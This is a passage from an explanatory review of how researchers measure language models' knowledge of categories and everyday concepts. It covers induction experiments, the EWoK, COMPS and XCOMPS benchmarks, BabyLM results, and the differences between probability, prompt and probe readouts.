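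The four models, all instruction-tuned and with 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered 79% to 85% of these questions correctly, where chance is 50%. With the text-based measure, which produced a different set of non-members, they answered 84% to 90% correctly. They also usually answered no when the two halves of the question mentioned different invented properties, so they were not just answering yes whenever the nouns were related.

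The models' tendency to answer yes also rose with similarity. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.68 for the measure based on human judgments, and between 0.26 and 0.42 for the one based on text. These figures partly reflect the choice of pairs. A model that used only membership would answer yes for the eagle and no for the cabinet, which would also produce a positive correlation. Comparing members with other members is more informative. On average, models gave "yes" a higher probability for similar members than for dissimilar ones, but the probability was mostly above 50% for both. For non-members it was seldom above 50%, even when they were similar. The exception was Llama-3-8B, which on average favored yes for non-members that people judge to be similar. Membership therefore mostly determined which answer these models favored, and similarity affected how strongly they favored it.

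### Replacing part of a model's activations

Rodriguez and colleagues also looked for where each model computes whether one thing is a kind of another. They used distributed alignment search, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model processes a question about birds and orchids, to which it should answer no, and another about birds and robins. The method learns to pick out a part of the activations, at one layer and one word, that carries the relevant information. The researchers copy that part from the robin run into the orchid run and change nothing else. If it carries category membership, the answer about orchids should change to yes.

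The score is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer that membership predicts. Because the method is trained, it might create an effect the model doesn't normally have. To check for this, the researchers trained it to produce two irrelevant words, "chart" and "view", instead of yes and no, and this always worked less well.

The swaps had strong effects in the early-to-middle layers around the last token of the second noun ("robins"). They had little effect at the first noun, as expected, because a model that processes text from left to right can't compare the two nouns before it reaches the second.

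The researchers had found these parts using a balanced mixture of pairs. They then tested the parts only on misleading pairs, meaning dissimilar members and similar non-members. The table uses the similarity measure based on human judgments.

| Model | Correct answers without a swap | Successful swaps, balanced pairs | Successful swaps, misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
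| Mistral-7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

With the text-based measure, the drop was only three to five points. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that models do not represent category membership separately from similarity. The drop is good evidence that similarity affects the outcome, but weaker evidence about the stage at which it acts. A swap counts as successful only if the final answer is right, and on misleading pairs similarity already pulls the model towards a wrong answer. Similarity could therefore lower the score by acting at some later stage.

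A further result suggests that the models are not performing inheritance in the strict sense, which runs from a category to its members, as from birds to robins. If robins are daxable, it doesn't follow that birds are. When the researchers swapped the two nouns, Gemma-2-9B changed its answer from yes to no for 49% of the pairs of a category and its member, and Gemma-2-2B for only 24%. Extending a property from robins to birds can be a reasonable guess, and people do it too. But a model that answers yes in both directions may be responding to the nouns being related and not to which is the broader category. The result also depends on the wording of the prompt, and a different prompt raised the figure for Gemma-2-2B to 55%.

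### Eight invented entities

With real animals, researchers can't tell how often a model has already been trained on text about what robins and sparrows have in common. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing both the entities and the properties. They then mixed sentences about these inventions into the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Both are open model families with published versions from many stages of training.

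Eight entities formed a three-level tree, with four pairs nested in two groups of four entities, which made up the whole set. Each pair, each group and the whole set had two properties of its own, so every entity had six. The two members of a pair shared all six. An entity shared four with each member of the other pair in its group and two with each entity outside the group. The text about the entities never named a category or mentioned a tree. It consisted only of sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely", in 30 different phrasings, which made up about 2% to 4% of the training text for 5,000 steps.

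One entity, bisder, also had an extra property, *P*, which the text never ascribed to its partner, the target *E*. Each of the six entities outside this pair, the controls *C*, had an extra property of its own. The researchers then measured whether the model, given the text saying that bisder has *P*, assigned *P* a higher probability for the target than for the controls. This tests property induction rather than inheritance, because the inference goes from one member of a category to another, as from robins to sparrows.

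The induction advantage puts a number on this:

induction advantage = (1/|*F*|) Σ over *f* in *F* of [ log p(*P* given *f*(*E*)) − (1/|*C*|) Σ over *i* of log p(*Cᵢ* given *f*(*E*)) ]

Here *F* is a set of sentence openings, |*F*| is the number of openings, and *f*(*E*) is an opening with the target's name filled in. The advantage is the log-probability of *P* minus the average log-probability of the controls, averaged over all the openings. The study used twelve openings and six controls, but the following example uses two openings and three controls, with invented numbers.

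| Opening | log p(*P*) | log p of the controls | Average of the controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruper …" | −4.0 | −5.0, −5.5, −6.0 | −5.5 | 1.5 |
| "It is known that ruper …" | −4.6 | −5.2, −5.4, −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.9 |

The induction advantage is 1.2, the average of 1.5 and 0.9. Undoing the logarithm shows that *P* is about 3.3 times as probable for the target as for a typical control. An advantage of zero would mean that the model extends properties to the target regardless of category. The name is the same throughout and the completions all have the same number of tokens, so the result can't come from an odd name or a long word.

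### What the models learned

In both Pythia and OLMo 2, the facts stated in training became the most probable, followed by *P* for the target and then the controls. Properties thus spread more within a pair than across pairs, although the models had only been trained to predict the next token. Removing the shared properties from the text eliminated the difference between *P* and the controls. This is the most convincing part of the study because it identifies the cause. Without shared properties, nothing in the text indicates which entities belong together.

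The tree also appeared in the models' internal activations. Sobotka and colleagues took the activations for each entity's name and grouped them by similarity, first into pairs and then into fours. The result matched the true tree exactly for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and nearly matched it for a small Pythia model. Neither matched before the training. Eight entities can be arranged in a balanced tree in 315 ways, so a random grouping would rarely match the true one. The balanced shape itself is not evidence, because the method always produces it.

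A tree in the activations does not show that the model has a special mechanism for categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, noted that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. They proved that, under mild conditions, this tendency alone arranges word representations so that the main directions of variation separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and further directions separate finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in a Gemma model and also in word2vec, a much simpler method that represents words based on the words that appear near them and does not draw inferences about a robin's properties. Showing that a model uses such a tree requires changing the activations and observing the effect on its answers, as Rodriguez and colleagues did.

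More surprisingly, larger models given the same amount of text about the invented entities memorised the stated facts faster but had a lower induction advantage. Among the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the smallest had the highest advantage, and the 1-billion OLMo 2 model did better than the 7-billion one. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly store each fact separately, while it is more efficient for a small one to represent what the entities have in common. This fits what Gülbahar and colleagues suggested about larger models' scores on COMPS.

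The study gave models of every size the same amount of text, whereas developers normally give larger models more, so this result doesn't mean that large models are generally worse at induction. Each model also kept the learning rate of its original training, so size may not have been the only difference. More training on ordinary text beforehand generally increased the advantage, which is the opposite of the effect of size.

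A lower advantage is also not clearly a fault. The study treats extending *P* to the target as correct, but the text ascribes *P* to only one entity, thousands of times. A model could reasonably treat *P* as peculiar to that entity. Heit notes that people extend some properties widely and treat others as idiosyncratic, and a model must do the same to learn that penguins don't fly.

Once training no longer included sentences about the invented entities, the models lost both the facts and the generalization within a few hundred steps. Even when training had favored one grouping, the models followed a conflicting one if the prompt contained enough examples of it.

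### From eight entities to natural concepts

The experiment shows that predicting text is enough to produce induction along category lines when members of a category share properties. The effect may differ in size for natural concepts, because the invented tree has no exceptions and its sentences appeared in every batch of training text. They appeared that often because, with sparser exposure, the models had failed to memorise even the stated facts. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or messier set of categories to weaken the effect without reversing it, but they have not tested this.

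The tree also can't show whether models go by category or by similarity, because the two always coincide in it. The target has an overlap of 86% with its partner, 44% with the other pair in its group and 18% with the rest, by the measure of shared properties used in COMPS. The tree has no member that differs from the others, as the penguin does, and no outsider that resembles them, as the bee does.

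Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used a larger structure of 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced all the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words. They gave the resulting facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either through further training or in its prompt. For example, the model might be given the facts that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and then have to infer that gruds are rony. It was considerably better at such inferences when the facts were in its prompt than after plain training.

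It helped very little when the text revealed only a category's parent. Such categories are the closest equivalent to the muffelet, known only to be a dog, because the model can't compare their properties with those of anything else. The wrong answers were also hard to rule out, since each was true of some other category. COMPS models had done well with a wug known only to be a robin, as long as there was no distractor. But they had read about robins many times before, whereas here the parent category was also new.

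## EWoK: everyday concepts tested in context

COMPS tests which properties a model connects with which creature, but much everyday knowledge isn't a list of properties. Someone who understands "left", for example, can work out which side of a person a piano is on after the person turns. Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK) tests concepts like this by describing a small situation and checking whether the description raises the probability the model gives to the right conclusion. Ivanova and colleagues first posted the test in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025.

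### Concepts, templates and fillers

EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 domains, which include social interactions and physical domains such as spatial relations and material properties. Ivanova and colleagues took the domains from cognitive science, where research suggests that the human brain has dedicated machinery for many of them. Items often contrast two concepts, such as left and right, help and hinder, or friend and enemy.

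The researchers wrote small building blocks and rules for combining them into templates with gaps for people, objects and places. A program then generated the test items by filling the gaps with suitable words, called fillers. For example, a template about an object in front of a person who turns left can produce an item about Ali and a piano, or one about someone else and a chair. Each new set of fillers makes a new version of the test, and the researchers ran the models on five versions.

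The two halves of an item may differ by an opposite word, an added "not", or a swap of two names that changes, for example, who helped whom. Swaps are the hardest to solve by word association because both halves contain exactly the same words.

### Two contexts and two targets

Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target is plausible in only one of the contexts.

| Context | "The piano is right of Ali." | "The piano is left of Ali." |
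|---|---|---|
| "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left." | plausible | implausible |
| "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right." | implausible | plausible |

Call the contexts C1 and C2 and the targets T1 and T2. The model has to get two comparisons right:

log p(T1 given C1) > log p(T1 given C2)

log p(T2 given C2) > log p(T2 given C1)

Each comparison is worth half the item and a tie earns half of that, so the chance level is 50%.

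Suppose a model ignores the context and assigns a higher probability to "left of Ali" than to "right of Ali". It gives T1 a log-probability of −9 and T2 a log-probability of −8, whichever way Ali turns. Each target is equally probable after both contexts, so both comparisons are ties and the model scores 50%. Some researchers instead compare the two targets after a given context. The same model then chooses T2 both times, which is right after C2 and wrong after C1, so it scores 50% again. A stronger preference for one sentence wouldn't raise the score under either method.

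The design also controls for a preference between contexts. If "Ali turns left" made every later sentence about the piano more probable, the model would pass the first comparison and fail the second. COMPS lacks this control. A model that gives any phrase beginning with "can" a lower probability after "A penguin" than after "A robin" will pass the item about flying even if it knows nothing about flight. Adding a property that penguins have and robins lack would reveal this preference.

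A model can't solve the piano example by repeating words either. Language models often assign a higher probability to a word that has just occurred. A model that relied only on this tendency would favor "left of Ali" after "Ali turns left" and get both comparisons wrong, because the piano ends up on the side opposite the turn.

### What 20 open models scored

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. As with COMPS, the results are now out of date. The last column below estimates the share each model knows, using the same crude assumption as before, that a model guesses whatever it doesn't know. That share is twice its score, minus one.

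| | Score | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.95 | 90% |
| Best model | 0.80 | 60% |
| Social interactions, average of models | 0.86 | 72% |
| Spatial relations, average of models | 0.62 | 24% |

The models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations. One likely reason is that text about someone who helps tends to contain other friendly words, which can let a model pick the right target without tracking who did what. "Left" and "right" appear in nearly the same contexts, and the answer depends on which way Ali was facing and how he moved. The high social score is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. It is also harder to attribute the low spatial score to wording.

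The models mostly did well or badly on the same domains, but their pattern did not always match the human one. They also did worse in nearly all cases when the researchers asked for a written rating or choice instead of comparing probabilities.

### Signs of surface cues

Changing only the fillers moved some models' scores by up to 0.07. Whether the object is a piano or a chair should make no difference to where it is after Ali turns. The effect on single items must often be larger than the total suggests, because answers that change from wrong to right cancel out those that change from right to wrong. If two models differ by 0.03 or 0.04 on one version of the test, another set of names and objects might reverse their ranking.

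In the 2024 version of the paper, Ivanova and colleagues compared the models with a bag-of-words baseline, which considers the words in a text but not their order. The baseline's results predicted which items the language models would get right, but did not predict human accuracy. This suggests that the models relied partly on the same word associations. They can't have relied on them entirely, because the baseline scored only 0.39, which is below chance. Items like the piano one may explain the low score, since the word that matches the context there belongs to the wrong target.

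Similarly, model accuracy correlated strongly with length and word frequency, while human accuracy correlated weakly or not at all. Overall, the models did worse on items with common words, which Ivanova and colleagues attributed to the hard domains happening to use common words. Within a domain, the models did better on items with more common words, as one would expect from systems that learn from text.

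Part of the contrast with people may be statistical, because humans got 95% of the answers right, which leaves little variation for any feature to predict. But the high human accuracy can't explain why the models' successes follow word statistics so closely.

### When the answer key is wrong

Templates make it easy to produce thousands of items, but a filler can change the meaning of a situation in ways the designers did not foresee. For example, a template might pair an object inside a container with the conclusion that a person outside can't see it, which is true of a wooden box but not of a glass jar. Ivanova and colleagues found a similar problem in an item with a cooler in a car, where the choice of objects affected which sentence was plausible. A model marked wrong on such an item may have understood the situation correctly. Fillers may also cause some of the 0.07 variation between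 versions of the test, so not all of it is necessarily due to inconsistency in the model.

People can also disagree with the answer key because they are wrong. Some of the human errors involved compass directions. When a person turns around, an object that was on their left is now on their right, but an object to the north is still to the north. People can easily treat the two cases alike, and a test that took its answers from a majority vote might record the mistake as correct.

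The human score therefore falls short of 1.00 partly because some items are faulty, and no one should be expected to get those "right", and partly because people make slips that a careful model could avoid. Together, these account for only 5 points, too few to explain the 15-point gap between people and a model at 0.80. But if a model scored around 0.95, a difference of a few points from the human score would mean almost nothing until someone had checked the items the model missed.

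### Keeping the test out of training data

A model that has seen the items in training may recall the answers, so Ivanova and colleagues prohibit posting EWoK data online as plain text, where programs that gather training text would find it. Anyone who trains a model on the data must say so. They also chose not to test models available only through a company's online service, because outsiders can't check what those models were trained on.

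The terms work only if people follow them, and a single careless upload would defeat them. As a second defence, researchers can use the templates to generate a version with new fillers. A model that had memorised only the old sentences should do worse on the new version, but one that had learned from them how the templates work might not.

### Small models and how much text they need

The main users of EWoK and COMPS in 2025 and 2026 have been researchers who train small models on limited text, especially for the BabyLM Challenge. In the challenge's two English tracks, a model may train on its 10 or 100 million words repeatedly, until it has processed ten times that amount (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*). The organisers rank entries by the average of nine measures, including grammar, EWoK, COMPS and how well a model's predictions match human reading times.

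Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on even less data. They used transcripts of video recorded from the viewpoint of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, and others on mixtures of families. The pooled transcripts contained about 2.8 million tokens. The first row of the table below shows their GPT-2 model trained on the pooled transcripts. The other rows come from the BabyLM leaderboard of September 2026, as reported by Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Chance is 50% in every column.

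| Training text | Model | Grammar | COMPS | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million tokens | GPT-2, all families | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| 10 million words | official GPT-2 baseline | 65.2% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| 100 million words | official GPT-2 baseline | 74.7% | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| 100 million words | highest EWoK score in its track | 79.5% | 59.2% | 59.5% |

The first row uses Zorro, a grammar test with a simple vocabulary, and the others use BLiMP, so the grammar scores in the first two rows are not comparable. Within each study, though, models learn a good deal of grammar from amounts of text that teach them almost nothing measurable by COMPS or EWoK. In the family study, the average grammar score rose from 55% for single-family GPT-2 models to 67% for the pooled model, while the EWoK score stayed at 50%. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the EWoK result, because Feng and colleagues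 kept only test items whose words all appeared in the transcripts.

Someone guessing on all 8,748 comparisons in the full EWoK set would score within about one point of 50% about 95% of the time, and the 10-million-word baseline falls inside that range. One of Brasoveanu and colleagues' models, whose training broke down and never recovered, scored 50.2%, less than half a point below the baseline. Their better model for the smaller track scored 52.9%, ranking sixth of 127 entries on EWoK. By the conversion used above, that score is equivalent to knowing about 6% of the answers.

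Small differences between entries are also unreliable because scores vary with the random numbers used to start training. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained the same design on 100 million words three times, changing only those numbers, and got EWoK scores of 56.7%, 55.2% and 55.4%. The best entry beat the baseline by about five points, well above this variation. This shows that a model can score higher with the same amount of text, but we can't tell which change was responsible, because the best entry also has three times as many parameters and a different design and training method.

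The leaderboard's single COMPS score combines plain property questions with ones that have distractors, which hides the difference between them, the most informative part of the result. For the 22 models that Misra and colleagues tested, a simple average of the four original sets is about 61%. The 59.2% in the table may therefore reflect both fairly good property knowledge and the same failure to keep two creatures apart.

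A tenfold increase in text raised the baseline's EWoK score by less than four points. If every further tenfold increase added the same amount, a model would need hundreds of trillions of words to reach 80%. But the best model in the original study reached 80% in 2024, and Feng and colleagues estimate that modern large models train on roughly one to ten trillion words. So scores must start rising faster with more text at some point, or the improvement must come partly from larger models.

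The content of the text also matters. Feng and colleagues trained other models on up to 200 million words of simple, GPT-4-written conversations between children and caregivers. Scores on meaning and world knowledge rose more steeply with more of this text than with more real family talk. A parent and a toddler looking at a spill have little need to say that it is wet. The child learns this by seeing and touching, which a model trained only on the transcript cannot do. The near-chance scores thus indicate that the words children hear contain little of this knowledge, and they are poor evidence about how efficiently children learn.

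### Larger models

Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested 19 versions of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model saved during its training. Its scores on BLiMP and COMPS levelled off fairly early, while its EWoK score rose more gradually. The paper gives the chance level on EWoK as 25% rather than the usual 50%, which matches paired scoring, where an item counts only if both comparisons are right. A score of 45% would therefore be well above chance in this paper, though it would be below chance under the usual scoring.

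The study was mainly about phrases such as "let alone". Someone who says "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. From one saved version of a model to the next, gains in understanding these phrases correlated moderately (0.48) with gains on EWoK's physical-relations domain. This is some evidence that EWoK measures knowledge a model can use elsewhere, although two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other.

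The leading models of 2025 and 2026 have no published scores on EWoK or COMPS. Scoring a model by comparing probabilities requires the probability it assigns to a given sentence, which companies often don't provide, and the original researchers' rule against testing closed models excludes most of the strongest ones. The gap between 0.80 and 0.95 was therefore measured on open models of 2024 and doesn't establish a limit on what current models can do.

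## Probabilities, written answers and probes: three ways of asking the same question

The scores on COMPS and EWoK come mostly from comparing the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text. Researchers can also ask the model a question in words, or train a probe to find the answer in its internal activations. Each of these methods is a readout, a way of getting an answer from a model, and different readouts can give very different scores for the same knowledge. XCOMPS, a version of COMPS in 17 languages other than English, uses all three on the same items, which makes them easier to compare.

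### The XCOMPS experiment

*XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reuses the 521 concepts and the wrong answers from COMPS. For the property "is used for heating food", the right concept is a toaster. The wrong ones are a coffee maker, a refrigerator, a kettle and a wren, which is the random choice.

Single words are hard to translate without context. The English word "bat", for example, can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, while German and Chinese have separate words for the two. Language experts therefore translated the concepts and properties into German and Chinese first. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the English, German and Chinese versions to translate them into the other 15 languages. Human experts corrected the results, and GPT-4o then built the sentences.

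The researchers tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three ways:

| Readout | What the model processes | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | The toaster sentence and the kettle sentence, separately | The toaster sentence is more probable |
| Direct question | A question about which of the two heats food | "Toaster" is the more probable answer |
| Probe | The same two sentences, separately | A classifier trained on the activations labels each sentence correctly |

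Even for the direct question, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two names as answers instead of having the model write a reply. This avoids replies that fit neither option, but it is not quite what happens when someone uses a chatbot.

The paper shows its scores only in charts, but its text describes the main patterns. The model did fairly well in English and noticeably worse in languages with less training text, such as Hungarian and Catalan. As in the original COMPS, the high scores all came from pairs with a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as the wren.

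Scores also tended to be lower in languages with more complex word forms. They were highest in Chinese and Vietnamese, which have almost no word endings, and lowest in languages such as Hungarian and Turkish, which attach several endings to a word. This comparison is weak because it has only two languages at one end and four at the other, and they differ in many ways besides grammar. Errors in the test sentences may also have lowered some scores. The paper's Hungarian example lacks the ending that should mark the toaster as the object of the verb. If such mistakes are common, they would mostly affect the languages with the most endings.

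The probabilities and the probe gave closely correlated results. The paper draws no similar conclusion about the direct question. Correlated methods can still produce very different scores. In an earlier study by much the same team, *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on grammar and on COMPS items in English, Chinese and German. The probe scored highest, followed by probabilities and then questions. On syntax, the probe reached 97% and the questions only 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

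He and colleagues conclude that the probe comes closest to measuring the models' competence (the knowledge they have), while the other two readouts measure performance (how well they use that knowledge in a task). However, a probe learns from thousands of labelled examples and the other two readouts got none, which may explain some of its lead.

### Word frequency and competing phrasings

COMPS keeps the frequency of a concept's name out of the score. According to its paper, XCOMPS compares whole sentences, so a false sentence could score higher than a true one just because "kettle" is a more common word than "toaster". The direct question has a similar problem because it compares the probabilities of two different names. In languages the model has seen little of, these effects of word frequency could hide some of the model's knowledge.

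Comparing sentences in pairs removes some of these effects but not all. In the grammar study described earlier, Hu and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, so most of what affects one affects the other. This correlation weakens as the sentences differ more in meaning. The sentences in a concept pair always differ in meaning, so less cancels out when they are compared. By contrast, *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a grammar test that controls for word frequency, reports an average frequency gap of only 1.5 points for models without instruction tuning.

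A less obvious problem is that different phrasings of the same answer compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose from a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. People choose the whirlpool bath. A language model spreads its probability over every possible answer, including ones that aren't on the list, and much of it goes to "bathtub". "Whirlpool bath" means nearly the same thing but is a rare phrase, so it may end up less probable than "puddle", in which case the model gets the question wrong even though it gave much of its probability to an answer with the right meaning.

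Their remedy is to measure how much the question raises the probability of each answer:

corrected score = log p(answer given the question) − log p(answer given a neutral opening)

The neutral opening is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". The following numbers are invented:

| Answer | After the question | After the neutral opening | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 200 |
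| puddle | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 10 |

The model chooses the puddle when answers are ranked by raw probability, but the whirlpool bath when they are ranked by the corrected score, because the question makes that phrase 200 times as probable as before. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on the easier questions of ARC, another science test, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%.

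The correction would not change any answer in COMPS, because both versions of an item end in the same phrase, such as "can fly", and it would subtract the same amount from both scores. But the possible continuations of a concept's name still compete, because their probabilities have to add up to one. An elephant has a trunk, tusks and enormous ears, and each of these leaves less probability for "has a tail". An animal with fewer distinctive features could therefore score higher for having a tail, even if the model has learned that both animals have one.

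Competing phrasings can change which option ranks first only if the probability outside the listed options exceeds the gap between the top two, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out. If "bath" has a probability of 0.60 and "puddle" 0.25, only 0.15 is left for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to phrases meaning "puddle", "bath" would still rank first. In the whirlpool example, the gap is 0.002 and more than 0.99 of the probability is outside the options, so the ranking is weak evidence of which meaning is more probable.

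### What a question adds

Asking the model a question avoids some of these problems but gives it an additional task. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the beginning in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. To answer the question correctly, the model has to interpret it and report on its own predictions, as well as get the grammar right.

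Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, from a Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to versions of GPT-3.5, and worded each question in three ways. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, decide which of two things was more likely, such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview, and judge whether sentences were grammatical. Probabilities gave the best results in nearly every case. The two methods generally agreed less on individual items as the task became less like predicting the next word.

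Failure on a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a model's errors do show what it lacks, because extra time doesn't help it, whereas a tired or hurried person may make a mistake and correct it later. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities may contain information that the model fails to use when asked about it, and that examples or written reasoning can sometimes bring out that information. This reply seems right about knowledge, but anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot will give users correct answers has to test its answers.

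When Ivanova and colleagues collected written ratings on EWoK, Llama-3-70B fell to 59% and MPT-7B to 2% under strict scoring, which requires a higher rating for the plausible version. Random ratings on a five-point scale would meet that requirement 40% of the time, so MPT-7B must have given the two versions the same rating almost every time, or no usable rating at all. Its score therefore reflects how it handles rating scales and is almost no evidence of what it knows about pianos or friendship.

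Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied an idea from child psychology to language models. Infants of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they have learned. Such extra requirements are called task demands, and Hu and Frank predicted that they would hinder weaker models more than stronger ones.

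They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none instruction-tuned. Two of the tests compared measuring a model's probabilities with asking it questions. The other two compared having it choose between given answers with having it write one freely, which they expected to be harder. They measured most of the gaps in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which gives a difference more weight near 100% than near 50%. If a small model scores 80% by probability and 55% when asked, the gap is about 1.2. For a larger model that scores 90% and 85%, it is about 0.5.

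The gap generally shrank as models grew, and this effect was statistically significant for number puzzles, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The larger models strongly preferred tempting wrong answers like this even when the researchers only compared probabilities. In the Pythia models, the gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also tested ten saved versions of one model from different stages of its training, and its abilities appeared earlier with the easier readouts.

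The distinction between easy and demanding formats is informal, and the format expected to be easier can turn out to be harder. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing between them, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately made hard to rule out. Still, the results support using probabilities to test the very small models in the BabyLM Challenge, because questions would mostly test whether those models can follow instructions.

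### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The advantage of probabilities is much less certain for models trained extensively to answer questions, which are the models most people now use. *FreqBLiMP* compared instruction-tuned models with the versions they were built from. Instruction tuning consistently lowered accuracy measured by sentence probability, but it could make the same judgments easier to get by asking. A model trained on conversations may assign a low probability to a bare sentence simply because it doesn't look like part of a conversation. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, raises a similar concern about scoring instruction-tuned models by how they complete a sentence. The study retested its 21 instruction-tuned models with questions in the format each had been trained on.

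The 2024 study by He and colleagues had already found part of this pattern. Instruction tuning significantly improved the models' answers to grammar questions but hardly changed the probe's scores, which suggests that the models mainly got better at using information they already encoded. Their answers on COMPS items, though, did not improve much.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reversal, with questions producing higher accuracy than probabilities in nearly all models and settings. It tested inferences such as "some of the guests left" to "not all of them left". For some models, the correlation between the two methods was near zero or negative. But the paper defines accuracy as the share of items to which the model answers TRUE, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. Some of the advantage of questions may therefore come from a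 tendency to say yes.

The wording of a question can also matter more than the choice between questions and probabilities. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tested the principle that an unusual phrase suggests an unusual situation. Someone who says that Larry "caused the car to stop" probably doesn't mean that he used the brake in the normal way. The same Gemini model answered the same 188 items with three different prompts:

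| Prompt | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0 | 0% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 41 | 21.8% |
| Prompt about the linguistic principle | 188 | 100% |

With the direct question, the model answered "neutral" every time, meaning that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. That answer is defensible under strict logic, so the 0% partly reflects the model interpreting the question differently from the test. The 100% is also hard to interpret, because the prompt directed the model to the principle being tested. It shows that the model can apply the principle to particular sentences when prompted, but not that it would do so unprompted.

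For many of the strongest models, researchers can't choose which of these methods to use. Hu and Levy note that two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI removed access to some of the probabilities they had relied on. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, compares probabilities for open models but has to ask GPT-5 which sentence is more likely. It shuffles the order of the options because models may favor the first or second regardless of content. This is reasonable, but the scores of GPT-5 and the open models still come from different tests.

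There is even less evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A sentence probability measures such a model before it has written any steps. That may be enough to show whether the model connects robins with flying, but it could badly understate what the model can do with a problem like the piano and the turning man in EWoK. Probabilities therefore remain the safer readout for models without instruction tuning. When any other model scores low on one readout, that is a reason to try another before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

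### Building a probe

A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones, called activations. To build a probe for XCOMPS, the researchers first ran every sentence through the model and saved each layer's activations separately. They used the activations at the last token because a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence at that point.

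They then trained a logistic regression classifier on sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. It learns a weight for each activation, adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability:

p(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*))

Here the *h* values are the activations. Training determines the weights *w* and the constant *b* but does not change the language model. The last step is to test the classifier on sentences it wasn't trained on. He and colleagues divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

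The probe's scores aren't directly comparable with those from the other two readouts. For XCOMPS, He and colleagues report the probe's best layer, which gives it many chances to do well, whereas the probabilities come only from the model's final output. They also use the F1 score, which combines the share of sentences the probe labels acceptable that are acceptable with the share of all acceptable sentences that it finds. If half the sentences are acceptable, a probe that called them all acceptable would have 50% accuracy but, in the usual form of the score, an F1 of 0.67.

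A probe can also memorise. Each true sentence in COMPS appears in up to four pairs, once for each wrong concept, so a probe might see the same sentence in training and again in the test. The 2024 study checks for this by replacing the activations for each sentence with a fixed set of random numbers. These contain no information about toasters, but they do identify the sentence. If a probe trained on them scores *b*, the correction is:

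corrected score = score × (1 + (0.5 − *b*) / 0.5)

If the random numbers give 0.5, the score stays the same. If they give 0.6, a score of 0.90 falls to 0.72. The formula is rather crude, since with *b* at 0.45, a probe that scored 0.97 would get a corrected score of 1.07, above the maximum. The XCOMPS paper does not describe any such correction.

### What a probe may have learned instead

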